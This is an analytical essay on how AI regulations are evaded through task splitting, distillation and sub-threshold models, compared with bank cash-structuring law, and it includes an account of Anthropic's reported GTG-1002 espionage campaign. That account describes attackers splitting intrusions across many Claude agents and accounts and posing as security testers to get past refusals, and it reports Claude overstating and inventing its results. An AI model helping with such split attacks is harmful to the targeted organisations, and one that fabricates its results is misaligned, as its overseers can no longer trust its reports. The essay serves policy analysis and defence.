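# Task splitting and sub-threshold models: how use-based and capability-based AI rules are avoided

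## Two kinds of trigger and two ways to miss

Every rule on artificial intelligence (AI) needs a trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply. A use-based rule applies because of what somebody does, or intends to do, with an AI system. A capability-based rule applies because of what an AI model can do, or because of a measurable proxy for its capabilities. The model is the program at the core of an AI system, which a developer trains on a very large body of data. Many different products can run on the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as central to policy on the most advanced AI.

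People can avoid both use-based and capability-based rules. Someone with a forbidden project can split it into smaller tasks and give them to different people, models or services (task decomposition). A developer can build a sub-threshold model, which stays below the limit at which a capability-based rule applies but still has much of the ability that worried the lawmaker. These methods exploit different weaknesses, and fixing one can leave the other in place.

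### Rules about use

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, lists forbidden practices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. One entry bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software used at a film studio's test screening falls outside that ban because the setting is different. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as prohibiting practices rather than the technology itself.

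These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *Prohibited practices* that each one requires a case-by-case assessment. So an authority has to find out what the user was doing, but often no single prompt shows the user's purpose.

AI companies write use-based rules too. In *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI passes the Article 5 list on to customers in the EU and expects them to follow it. A company that enforces such a policy relies on the traffic on its own service.

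Lawmakers can also put both kinds of trigger into one provision. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5, one on realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. For the deployer, the person or organisation that uses a system, only purpose triggers the ban. For the provider, who puts the system on the market, the ban applies if the system is intended to produce such material. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make that output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Providers may still develop the underlying technical ability.

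### Rules about capability

Article 51 of the AI Act concerns general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

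That definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested yet, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would reach the threshold in about thirty days (2.6 million seconds).

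The presumption can be overridden in either direction. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer of a model above the compute threshold may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and may also amend the threshold. Formally, then, capability is the trigger and compute is only evidence of it. But designation requires officials to notice a model and act, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

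### Why regulators count arithmetic

Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons against basing the trigger directly on dangerous capabilities instead of compute. Researchers still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties would probably arise during training, when they are hardest to detect. A developer whose legal duties began when it discovered a dangerous property would also have a good reason not to look for one.

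Compute is therefore a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives the fullest defence of using it. The paper starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computation. Developers also cannot train a model without compute, and using less of it usually makes the model perform worse.

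The other advantages of compute are administrative. Officials can compare amounts of compute across different hardware. Developers plan how much they will use, so they know before training starts whether they will cross a threshold. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, because cloud companies already bill by the hours that chips run. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that the model cost "much more" than $100 million.

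They do not claim the proxy is exact. By their account, improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. The relation between compute and danger also varies by field. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a limit of 10^26 FLOP for models in general and a limit a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For these reasons, they want a compute limit to serve as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, with some way to update the limit.

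Ball and Ramakrishnan are more sceptical, and their main evidence is a pair of models that OpenAI released in September 2024. The larger, o1, reasons at length before it answers, and its answers improve with more time. This shifts part of the work from training to inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP, the limit in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. The figure is not public, and 10^26 is ten times the European limit, so it is unclear whether o1-mini would have escaped Article 51. Still, the two models show a large gain in ability that training compute would have reflected poorly.

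Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, arguing that training compute does not determine capability for the most advanced systems. As an illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

These positions are closer than they look. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a limit is hard for developers of the *most advanced* models to avoid, and a company that wants the best model probably does still need an enormous training run. But a company content to match the best model of some months ago may not need one. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared. The Act's definition also compares each model with the current leaders, so on a literal reading a small model that equals last year's leader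 may not have "high-impact capabilities", whatever harm last year's leader could have done.

### An essay about a canal

Suppose a school makes two rules about AI. Pupils may not have AI write their history essays, and a filter on the school network blocks any request for one. The school also requires the head teacher's approval for any model trained with more than 1,000 units of compute, because it assumes that only models trained with that much compute can write a convincing essay.

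A pupil who has to write about the decline of the town's canal asks an AI system for a list of reasons, then a paragraph on competition from the railway, then a paragraph on tolls, and finally help joining some paragraphs together. The filter rightly passes all four requests because none was for an essay, but the pupil still ends up with an essay to hand in.

The filter's test, T, passes each of the requests x_1, x_2, … x_n, but their combination would fail it. There may be nothing wrong with T, since a teacher who read the four requests together would recognise the essay at once. This is a *splitting failure*, in which the rule tests each part separately but the harm lies in the whole. Task decomposition is the standard way to cause one. Depositors do the same with cash when they keep each payment to a bank below a reporting limit, which the law calls structuring.

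Now suppose that the pupil's cousin collects thousands of essays from an approved model trained with 5,000 units of compute, and trains a small model to imitate them using 200 units. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another and usually stronger model, the teacher, is called distillation. The small model writes about canals nearly as well as its teacher, and it needs no approval. The school examines a complete model, not a piece of one, and counts its compute correctly, but 200 units is a poor guide to how well this model writes. If P(m) is the training compute of a model m, C(m) its ability, and p and c the levels that concern the school, then P(m) is below p while C(m) is above c. This is a *proxy failure*, which means that the measured quantity no longer tracks what it stands for.

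A group of small models can produce both failures together if the school tests each model separately and relies on compute to measure what the group can do. Three models plan, draft and correct the essay between them. If each took 400 units to train, each is under the limit, but the school can use an aggregation rule, which adds related parts together before testing them. The total is then 1,200 units, and the group needs approval. If each took 300 units, the total is 900, so the group passes even under the aggregation rule, although its essays are as good as those of the 5,000-unit model.

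Pistillo and colleagues collect warnings, going back to 2023, that developers might build several models below a limit and combine their outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also describe a developer with two models: a highly capable one that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker one that has some. The models' total compute would be a poor measure of the risk, because the risk comes from each model supplying what the other lacks.

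### The unit of a rule

Every rule has a unit, the object its test applies to, and the choice of unit determines what the rule leaves out. In the canal example, the filter's unit was the request and the approval rule's unit was the model.

| Unit | What the rule tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One message to an AI system | The project to which the message belongs |
| Account | Everything one customer sends to one provider | The customer's other accounts, and other providers |
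| Training run | The arithmetic performed in that run | Earlier runs and other models' outputs that contributed to the result |
| Model | The compute or the test results of one model | Other models working with it, and the computation spent when it runs |
| Company | Annual spending or revenue | Separate companies that share the work |

People avoid a rule by moving an activity from the unit the rule tests to one it doesn't. The pupil did this by splitting the essay request into four. Distillation also fits this description. The teacher model's developer used the compute needed to produce the ability in one training run, and the student model acquires it in another, where the compute count restarts at zero.

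According to Ansari, the compute rules now in force use the trained model as their unit, but ability increasingly comes from what happens after training, including software that lets a model use tools and keep a memory. One company may train a model, another modify it, a third offer it as a service and a customer send the requests, so a rule addressed to any one of them may miss what the others contribute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company as the unit, with an illustrative trigger of more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. They reason that large developers change more slowly than their models.

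AI agents complicate the choice further. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and sometimes directing other agents. The agent or program that divides the goal and assigns the parts to other agents is the orchestrator. Developers build systems this way because smaller tasks are easier to handle and cheap models can do many of them at once. Task decomposition is therefore ordinary in lawful software, so a regulator who finds a goal split across forty small requests cannot treat the split as a sign of evasion.

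We can compare cases from finance, export control and AI by asking what each rule measured, what escaped it, how lawmakers or companies tried to fix it, and what drawbacks the fix had.

Broadening a rule makes it harder to avoid, but also extends it to cases that may not need regulating. Lowering a compute limit brings in more sub-threshold models, but the number covered can grow quickly. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 by the time they wrote. Reading every request in the light of all the others would expose more divided projects, but it would also mean closer surveillance of every customer. Broad definitions can also cover too much. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have regulated AI systems that make important decisions about people, and it defined "decision" so broadly that it included the small choices leading up to the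 final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business advertising a job on social media might then have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

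## Cash deposits kept below the reporting limit

Banks faced the problem of splitting long before AI companies did. In response to criminals' growing use of banks in the 1960s, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to report large cash transactions to the Treasury. Many customers then divided their cash into smaller amounts to avoid these reports. The law now adds related transactions together, makes splitting them to avoid a report a separate crime, and requires banks to report suspicious patterns.

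### Which deposits each rule covers

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. The Treasury could have required customers to report as well but chose not to, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The bank must also record how it identified the customer, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids it from just writing "known customer" on the form.

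The aggregation rule treats several cash transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in a single business day and the bank knows that they are "by or on behalf of" the same person. Without this rule, a customer could avoid the limit by making two deposits of $6,000. According to the eCFR's *Aggregation*, the government's online text of the rule as of August 2026, a bank must count all its domestic branches together and treat weekend deposits as if they were made on the next business day. Because "on behalf of" includes deposits made by helpers, a bank must report $12,000 if it knows that three friends have each paid in $4,000 for the same man.

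It is harder to decide which deposits to count together when one customer owns several incorporated businesses. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, advised a bank with such a customer that common ownership alone does not require it to add the businesses' cash together, because the decision depends on all the facts. One relevant fact in FinCEN's later guidance is whether the owner uses one company's account to pay another's expenses.

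The aggregation rule still leaves out cash that a customer spreads over several days or several banks. A 1988 Treasury ruling, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 103*, describes a customer who went to a bank every day to buy cashier's checks with between $9,000 and $9,900 in cash, so the daily total never passed $10,000. A teller noticed the pattern, and also that the customer tried to use different tellers.

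The criminal offence covers this gap. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to structure a transaction "with one or more" financial institutions to evade the report, or to attempt or help someone else to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The transactions can be spread across different days and banks, but a prosecutor has to prove that they were structured to evade the report.

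Banks must also file a suspicious activity report when they suspect structuring, even if no single day's total passes the limit, so that prosecutors can learn about the deposits. The table shows how the three tools apply to simple cases.

| Cash paid in by one customer | Currency transaction report | Structuring offence | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 in one deposit | Yes | No | Only if something else looks wrong |
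| $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows both are for the same person | If the purpose was to avoid the report | If the bank suspects that purpose |
| $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday | No | If the purpose was to avoid the report | If the bank suspects that purpose |
| $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No | If the purpose was to avoid the report | Unlikely, since each bank sees one ordinary deposit |
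| A café's takings, which happen to be about $9,500 every Friday | No | No | Possibly, by mistake |

### Waldemar Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but not cashier's checks, and it provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks had to report large cash payments too, so he bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

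A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. He admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the banks' reports, but argued that he had not known that doing so was a crime. The statute at the time punished only a person "willfully violating" the ban, and in January 1994 the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. The ban already required an intent to evade the reports, so the majority held that "willfully" had to require something more. The government therefore had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

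Much of the disagreement was about whether splitting is wrong in itself. Justice Ginsburg, for the majority, gave examples of people with no crime to hide. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. The Court had also accepted in 1873 that a man who owed $20 could pay with two $10 checks to avoid a stamp duty on checks of $20 or more. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, replied that anyone guilty of structuring already knows about the bank's duty to report and sets out to deprive the government of information it is entitled to, so he did not think such a person needed further warning.

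The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, records that the decision forced the government to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. People already convicted also petitioned the courts to reopen their cases. Congress responded within nine months by removing the requirement that this offence be committed "willfully". Since September 1994 prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report, so Ginsburg's shopkeeper now commits a crime even if she earned all her money legally and has never heard of the ban.

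### Honest money and other costs

People much like the shopkeeper did lose money. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined a sample of the agency's structuring seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The IRS had used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to an offence without convicting the owner.

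In 83% of the sampled investigations, the money came from a legal source and the auditors found no tax violation, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017). These 231 cases cost the owners $17.3 million. Another 9.4% of the investigations involved illegal activity or illegally obtained money. The sample covers seizures by one agency, so it can't show what share of all structuring hides another crime. But it shows that an agency can enforce a law against structuring for years and mostly take money from people who obtained it legally.

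The head of the IRS's criminal investigators replied that his staff had broken no rule, since the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. He was correct. A large cash payment is only a possible sign of crime, and the structuring offence exists to stop people from avoiding the report. A person can therefore commit the offence without doing any of the harm that the report is meant to reveal.

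By then the IRS had changed its policy, in October 2014 according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. JD Supra reported that the new policy allowed the IRS to seize legally earned money for structuring alone only in exceptional circumstances and with a senior executive's approval. The auditors found several lapses after the change, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID's Narrow Reading*. In April 2017, days after the audit came out, members of both parties reintroduced a bill to limit such forfeitures (Money Laundering News, 2017). Congress enacted a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019.

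Supervision also costs money. The IRS programme that checks businesses' compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act spent about $97 million to assess about $39 million in penalties, according to a 2018 TIGTA audit. Penalties are a poor measure of the programme's value, because the reports businesses file are meant to help investigators and deter criminals. But the auditors concluded that referring penalty cases to FinCEN had little effect on compliance.

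The number of reports depends heavily on the limit, which the Treasury has lowered for some businesses and may raise nationally. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order requiring money services businesses, such as check cashers and currency exchanges, in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting cash to stay below $1,000, so it evidently expects structuring at the lower limit too. In the same month PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the Treasury may raise the longstanding national thresholds and take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

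FinCEN accepts in its proposed rule of April 2026 that no financial institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

### Why requests to an AI system don't add up

The aggregation rule works because deposits are all measured in dollars and can be added together. A bank that receives $6,000 and then $5,000 needs to know only who the money is for, so that it can add each deposit to that customer's running total. The order of the deposits and the reasons for them don't affect the sum.

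Harmless requests to an AI system have no such total. In the canal example, none of the pupil's four requests asked for an essay. Counting all requests or words would measure only how much somebody uses the service, and a busy law firm would pass any limit long before the pupil did. Adding up danger scores for each request wouldn't work either, because a thousand slightly worrying questions on unrelated subjects could score more than two innocuous ones whose answers combine into something dangerous.

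So the company has to judge the requests together, which is much harder than adding up deposits. Even 40 requests can be combined in about a trillion ways (2^40). A competent reviewer wouldn't need to check every combination, but would have to recognise the few requests that belong to the same project, perhaps among hundreds that don't.

The other conditions hold only partly for AI. A bank must verify who its customer is, while an AI company may know little more than an account and a payment card, and it sees only the traffic on its own service. Banks also report to one central bureau, which can connect deposits that look ordinary to each bank. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but an incident is usually visible only after someone has combined the parts of a split task.

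Reports of suspicious patterns transfer better to AI, because they depend on judgement instead of a total. The teller in the 1988 ruling could see that something was odd without a total above $10,000, but it helped that the purchases were all just below a published threshold. A use-based rule has no numerical threshold, so requests can't cluster just below one and provide the same clue.

A legislature could also make it an offence to divide a forbidden project to get past an AI company's checks. As with cash, the offence would depend on the person's purpose, but dividing the work would be weak evidence of that purpose. Few people have a reason to deposit $9,500 at each of several banks in one afternoon, whereas programmers routinely divide tasks. Without a requirement to prove purpose, the law would cover much of the lawful software industry. If it also required proof that the defendant knew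 the splitting was illegal, as *Ratzlaf* did, prosecutors might struggle as they did in 1994.

### Why training compute does

FLOP are much more like dollars. If a model is trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then with another 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, regardless of which data centres were used. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) explicitly draw the comparison with finance. They use "compute structuring" to mean dividing or disguising computation to avoid regulation, for example by spreading a training run over several cloud accounts.

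Their proposal copies most of the system banks use. Cloud companies would identify their customers, record the computation each one uses and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. The authors expect fewer than ten companies to have data centres that can train the most advanced models, so there would be few sets of records to combine. Cloud companies already collect most of the necessary data, but central reporting is only partly in place, and it would need the United States, the European Union and China to cooperate.

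The method differs from banking in the period over which the parts are added together and in the size of the parts examined. A business day would be too short for training runs, which commonly last about 100 days, so the method checks every interval between the start of a customer's earliest job and the end of the latest. It also checks how fast the computation accumulates. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on that rate so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a leading model, by which time others would have moved ahead. To enforce a total limit of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest examining individual jobs from about 10^24 FLOP, since a hundred jobs of that size would reach the limit.

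This would flag some innocent customers, such as a laboratory running a large weather simulation. Seferis and Fist accept these false positives because so few organisations can pay for computation on this scale. Their argument is reasonable, and cash reporting rules lack this advantage because they have to cover every café and market stall. The argument also depends on a flag leading to an inspection. In the IRS cases, officials wrongly treated the suspicious pattern as sufficient grounds for taking the money.

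The method has not had a real test, and the workloads in existing public cloud data do not resemble the training of the most advanced models. Seferis and Fist identify one way it could fail even if everyone reports honestly. Jobs that train one model at the same time normally exchange large amounts of data, and the method uses that traffic to link them. If developers learn to train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, there will be little traffic to detect.

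Even a perfect total would correct only the splitting failure, and the proxy failure gets worse over time. Inflation gradually brings more ordinary transactions above a fixed limit of $10,000, whereas better training methods allow more capable models to stay below a fixed limit in FLOP. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and a developer could stay far below the limit without splitting anything.

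## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and the division of work among agents

An AI company can't add up its customers' requests as a bank adds up deposits, so it has to recognise a forbidden project from the work itself. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, discovered that a group of customers was using Claude to break into other organisations' computer networks. The group had divided the work among many copies of the model. Nearly all the public evidence about the case comes from Anthropic.

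### What Anthropic reported

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

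The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from attacking other people's networks. This is a use-based rule, since a company's security staff may use the same product to look for weaknesses in the company's systems.

The attackers built their own software to divide each attack into small technical tasks and assign them to separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents lacked the context that would have revealed the purpose. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients' defences, which was believable because many organisations hire outsiders to attack their networks and report the weak points.

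Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the group had spread the work over many accounts (House Committee on Homeland Security, hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Each account used separate copies of Claude for different parts of the attacks. A check on single requests, or even on everything one account sent, could therefore miss the project.

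Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on work of the intrusions. It based the figure on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. Far more data also went into the model than text came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic put the human part at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People chose the targets, approved each move from examining a network to breaking into it, and decided what data to take. In an operation Anthropic had described a few months earlier, by contrast, people directed the work throughout.

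Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system raised an alarm and staff began to investigate immediately. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also shared technical evidence with other AI developers.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Repetition also exposed the bank customer in the 1988 Treasury ruling. Such a pattern takes time to appear, and GTG-1002 got into several networks before Anthropic had closed all of the group's accounts.

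Anthropic then improved its classifiers, the programs that sort traffic by risk. It also began building an early-warning system for autonomous attacks and studying better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. It gave no figures for how well these measures work or how many honest customers they block. The number of honest customers blocked matters because, as Graham told Congress, defenders use many of the same software tools as the attackers. A classifier that blocked every task involving these tools would also obstruct the people who protect networks. Anthropic's own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case.

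### Doubts about the account

Several security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Some called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. He asked why hackers would get what they want 90% of the time when honest users keep getting refusals, flattery and nonsense.

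Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results during the GTG-1002 campaign and sometimes invented them. It produced login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check whatever the model claimed to have achieved. Attackers can tolerate failure better than most users, because a spy who tries 30 organisations and gets into three has still gained something, while a company has no use for payroll software that works one time in ten.

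These errors make the 80 to 90% figure harder to interpret, because it is an estimate of how much of the work the AI did, not how much of that work was useful. An agent that spends an hour on a false lead increases the AI's share. Anthropic also corrected its post the day after publication. It had originally reported a peak of "thousands of requests per second", and changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is much lower, though still faster than a person can type.

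Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have worked better. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing new. Graham later agreed on that point, telling Congress that the campaign applied existing methods at scale.

Another complaint was that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers that other organisations can search for in their own records. Anthropic published none, so a company that feared it had been a target could not find out from the report. The trade publication SC Media wanted to know how Anthropic had identified the group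 and how often the attacks succeeded. It also looked for confirmation from victims or governments, but acknowledged that this often takes time.

China's foreign ministry replied that Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Graham described some of the evidence a month later. The group had disguised its connections with a sophisticated network, and its targets matched those of earlier Chinese operations. Its operators kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks, and observed China's national holidays. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but Graham released no data that others could test, and a careful impostor could imitate office hours.

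The lunch breaks may also indicate how autonomous the agents were. If Anthropic could see when the operators went to eat, some of the activity must have depended on people being at their desks. That fits Anthropic's description of agents waiting for approval, but it also fits a larger human role than the estimate suggests. CyberScoop took the second view in its headline, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accepted Anthropic's account and called the attack the start of a new era, but also stressed that human hackers had monitored the agents.

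Later references to the case don't necessarily add evidence. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns and methods, has an entry on it and attributes it to an actor with a "likely China nexus". Almost everything in the entry comes from a single source, apparently Anthropic's report. Anthropic suggested that attackers probably use other companies' models in the same way, but acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the same congressional hearing that his company had found malicious software that calls on AI models while it runs, for example to disguise its own code. His testimony supports the general claim that attackers now use AI for more than advice, but it doesn't address dividing work among agents.

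Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that the report includes indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it. The report still has no overall figures for misuse, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable, not typical. Readers therefore can't work out from it how many divided projects the company catches or misses.

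Most objections to the 2025 report concern how autonomous or impressive the attack was. They matter less for use-based rules, which fail whenever forbidden work gets past the check, whether a model did 85% of that work or 40%. Anthropic had reasons to make the attackers look formidable and its own detection look good, and Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced AI chips out of China. But the company had a less obvious motive to invent a failure of its own safeguards, so the claim that the divided tasks got through is among the more credible parts of the account.

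It is unclear how much splitting the work helped the attackers. They also pretended to be security testers, and Anthropic did not report what happened when they used only one of these deceptions. They would hardly have needed the pretense if every task had looked harmless on its own, so probably some tasks looked suspicious even in isolation and the model carried them out because of the pretense.

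### When software divides the work

When people divide a project by hand, as Waldemar Ratzlaf did with his cash, each extra part takes effort. An orchestrator divides the work itself, so the user spends the same few minutes whether there are four tasks or four hundred, and the only added cost is computation.

For two example stages of an attack, Anthropic's report puts Claude's working time at three to ten hours in total and the human operator's at 7 to 30 minutes. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. These figures leave out the labour of building the framework. The group, which Anthropic describes as well resourced, had to make that considerable investment before it saved any labour, but it could then use the same framework against one target after another.

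Dividing a project also makes it less reliable. If a project has ten parts that must all succeed, and an agent gets each part right 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), assuming the errors are independent. Someone has to find the faulty parts, which is harder when an agent reports success after failing. Claude's false claims therefore forced the operators to put back some of the human labour that the agents had saved. More reliable models would remove part of that burden, so lawmakers would be unwise to count on it.

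When a task is easy to split among agents, a use-based rule is weaker in a few ways. One safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which works best when the request shows what the user wants. An agent given one narrow task has less information about that. GTG-1002 withheld the context deliberately, but ordinary developers also give each agent only the information it needs, because this costs less and the agent is less likely to lose track. Requests that don't reveal their purpose are therefore normal in this kind of traffic and can't count as a warning sign.

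Agents also make dividing work even weaker evidence of intent. Ratzlaf chose to split his cash, but a person who gives an orchestrator a goal may never learn how many tasks it created or which agents received them. Someone charged with dividing a forbidden project could truthfully answer that the software divides every project. The prosecutor would do better to prove that the defendant set the forbidden goal than to rely on how the work was divided.

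An operation that sends two requests a second produces 7,200 in an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 60 hours to read them, and would still have to work out which ones belonged together. Companies therefore have to use software for the first review and have people check what it flags, as Anthropic did. How well this works depends on what the software compares, because a classifier that checks one message at a time can keep up with any speed and still fail to detect the larger operation.

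High speed can help the defender too. Several requests a second for hours don't look like a person typing questions, and this sustained activity exposed GTG-1002. But lawful agents also work quickly and for long periods, so this clue will probably become less useful as more companies use them. A patient attacker could also slow down, but would lose some of the advantage that made agents attractive.

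### Where the plan is kept

Agents do give an AI provider one advantage. A person who spreads ten questions over ten unconnected chats can keep the plan in their head, but an orchestrator has to store the goal, a list of the tasks and the results so far to decide what to do next. If the provider hosts the orchestrator, that material passes through its systems, and a reviewer or classifier could examine it as a whole.

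It is uncertain how far this was true of GTG-1002. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as the system that divided the attacks into tasks, and in another as an engine inside the attackers' larger program, which tracked progress and combined the results. The two descriptions may refer to different layers of the same operation. Either way, Claude seems to have received much of the plan. It kept its working context over several days and wrote detailed records of what the agents had found and done. These records allowed one operator to take over from another.

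Those records presumably helped Anthropic's investigators reconstruct the campaign in ten days, although the company doesn't say so. If the notes described a whole intrusion, some of Anthropic's own traffic already revealed the purpose that the separate tasks concealed, and the company may have missed a chance to detect the campaign sooner. Checking such notes early would be a better use of a reviewer's time than reading thousands of individual requests. In the canal example, the equivalent would be a planning note headed "essay on the decline of the canal", which the school's filter could have caught without reading anything else.

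A legislature could require companies that host agents to check the orchestrator's goal as well as the separate tasks. This monitoring would be more intrusive, because an orchestrator may hold much more information than a single message usually reveals. One working for a law firm may hold the strategy for an entire case, and one working for a manufacturer may hold the design of an unreleased product.

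The provider also loses this advantage when the orchestrator runs outside its systems. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect the campaign and warn the government because the attackers had to use an American company's systems. An attacker who keeps the orchestrator on a private computer sends out only the parts, perhaps to several companies. Each provider must then judge scattered requests again, but now software writes them and can produce as many as the attacker wants. An attacker who runs small models privately may not need to send any requests.

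### False purposes and missing ones

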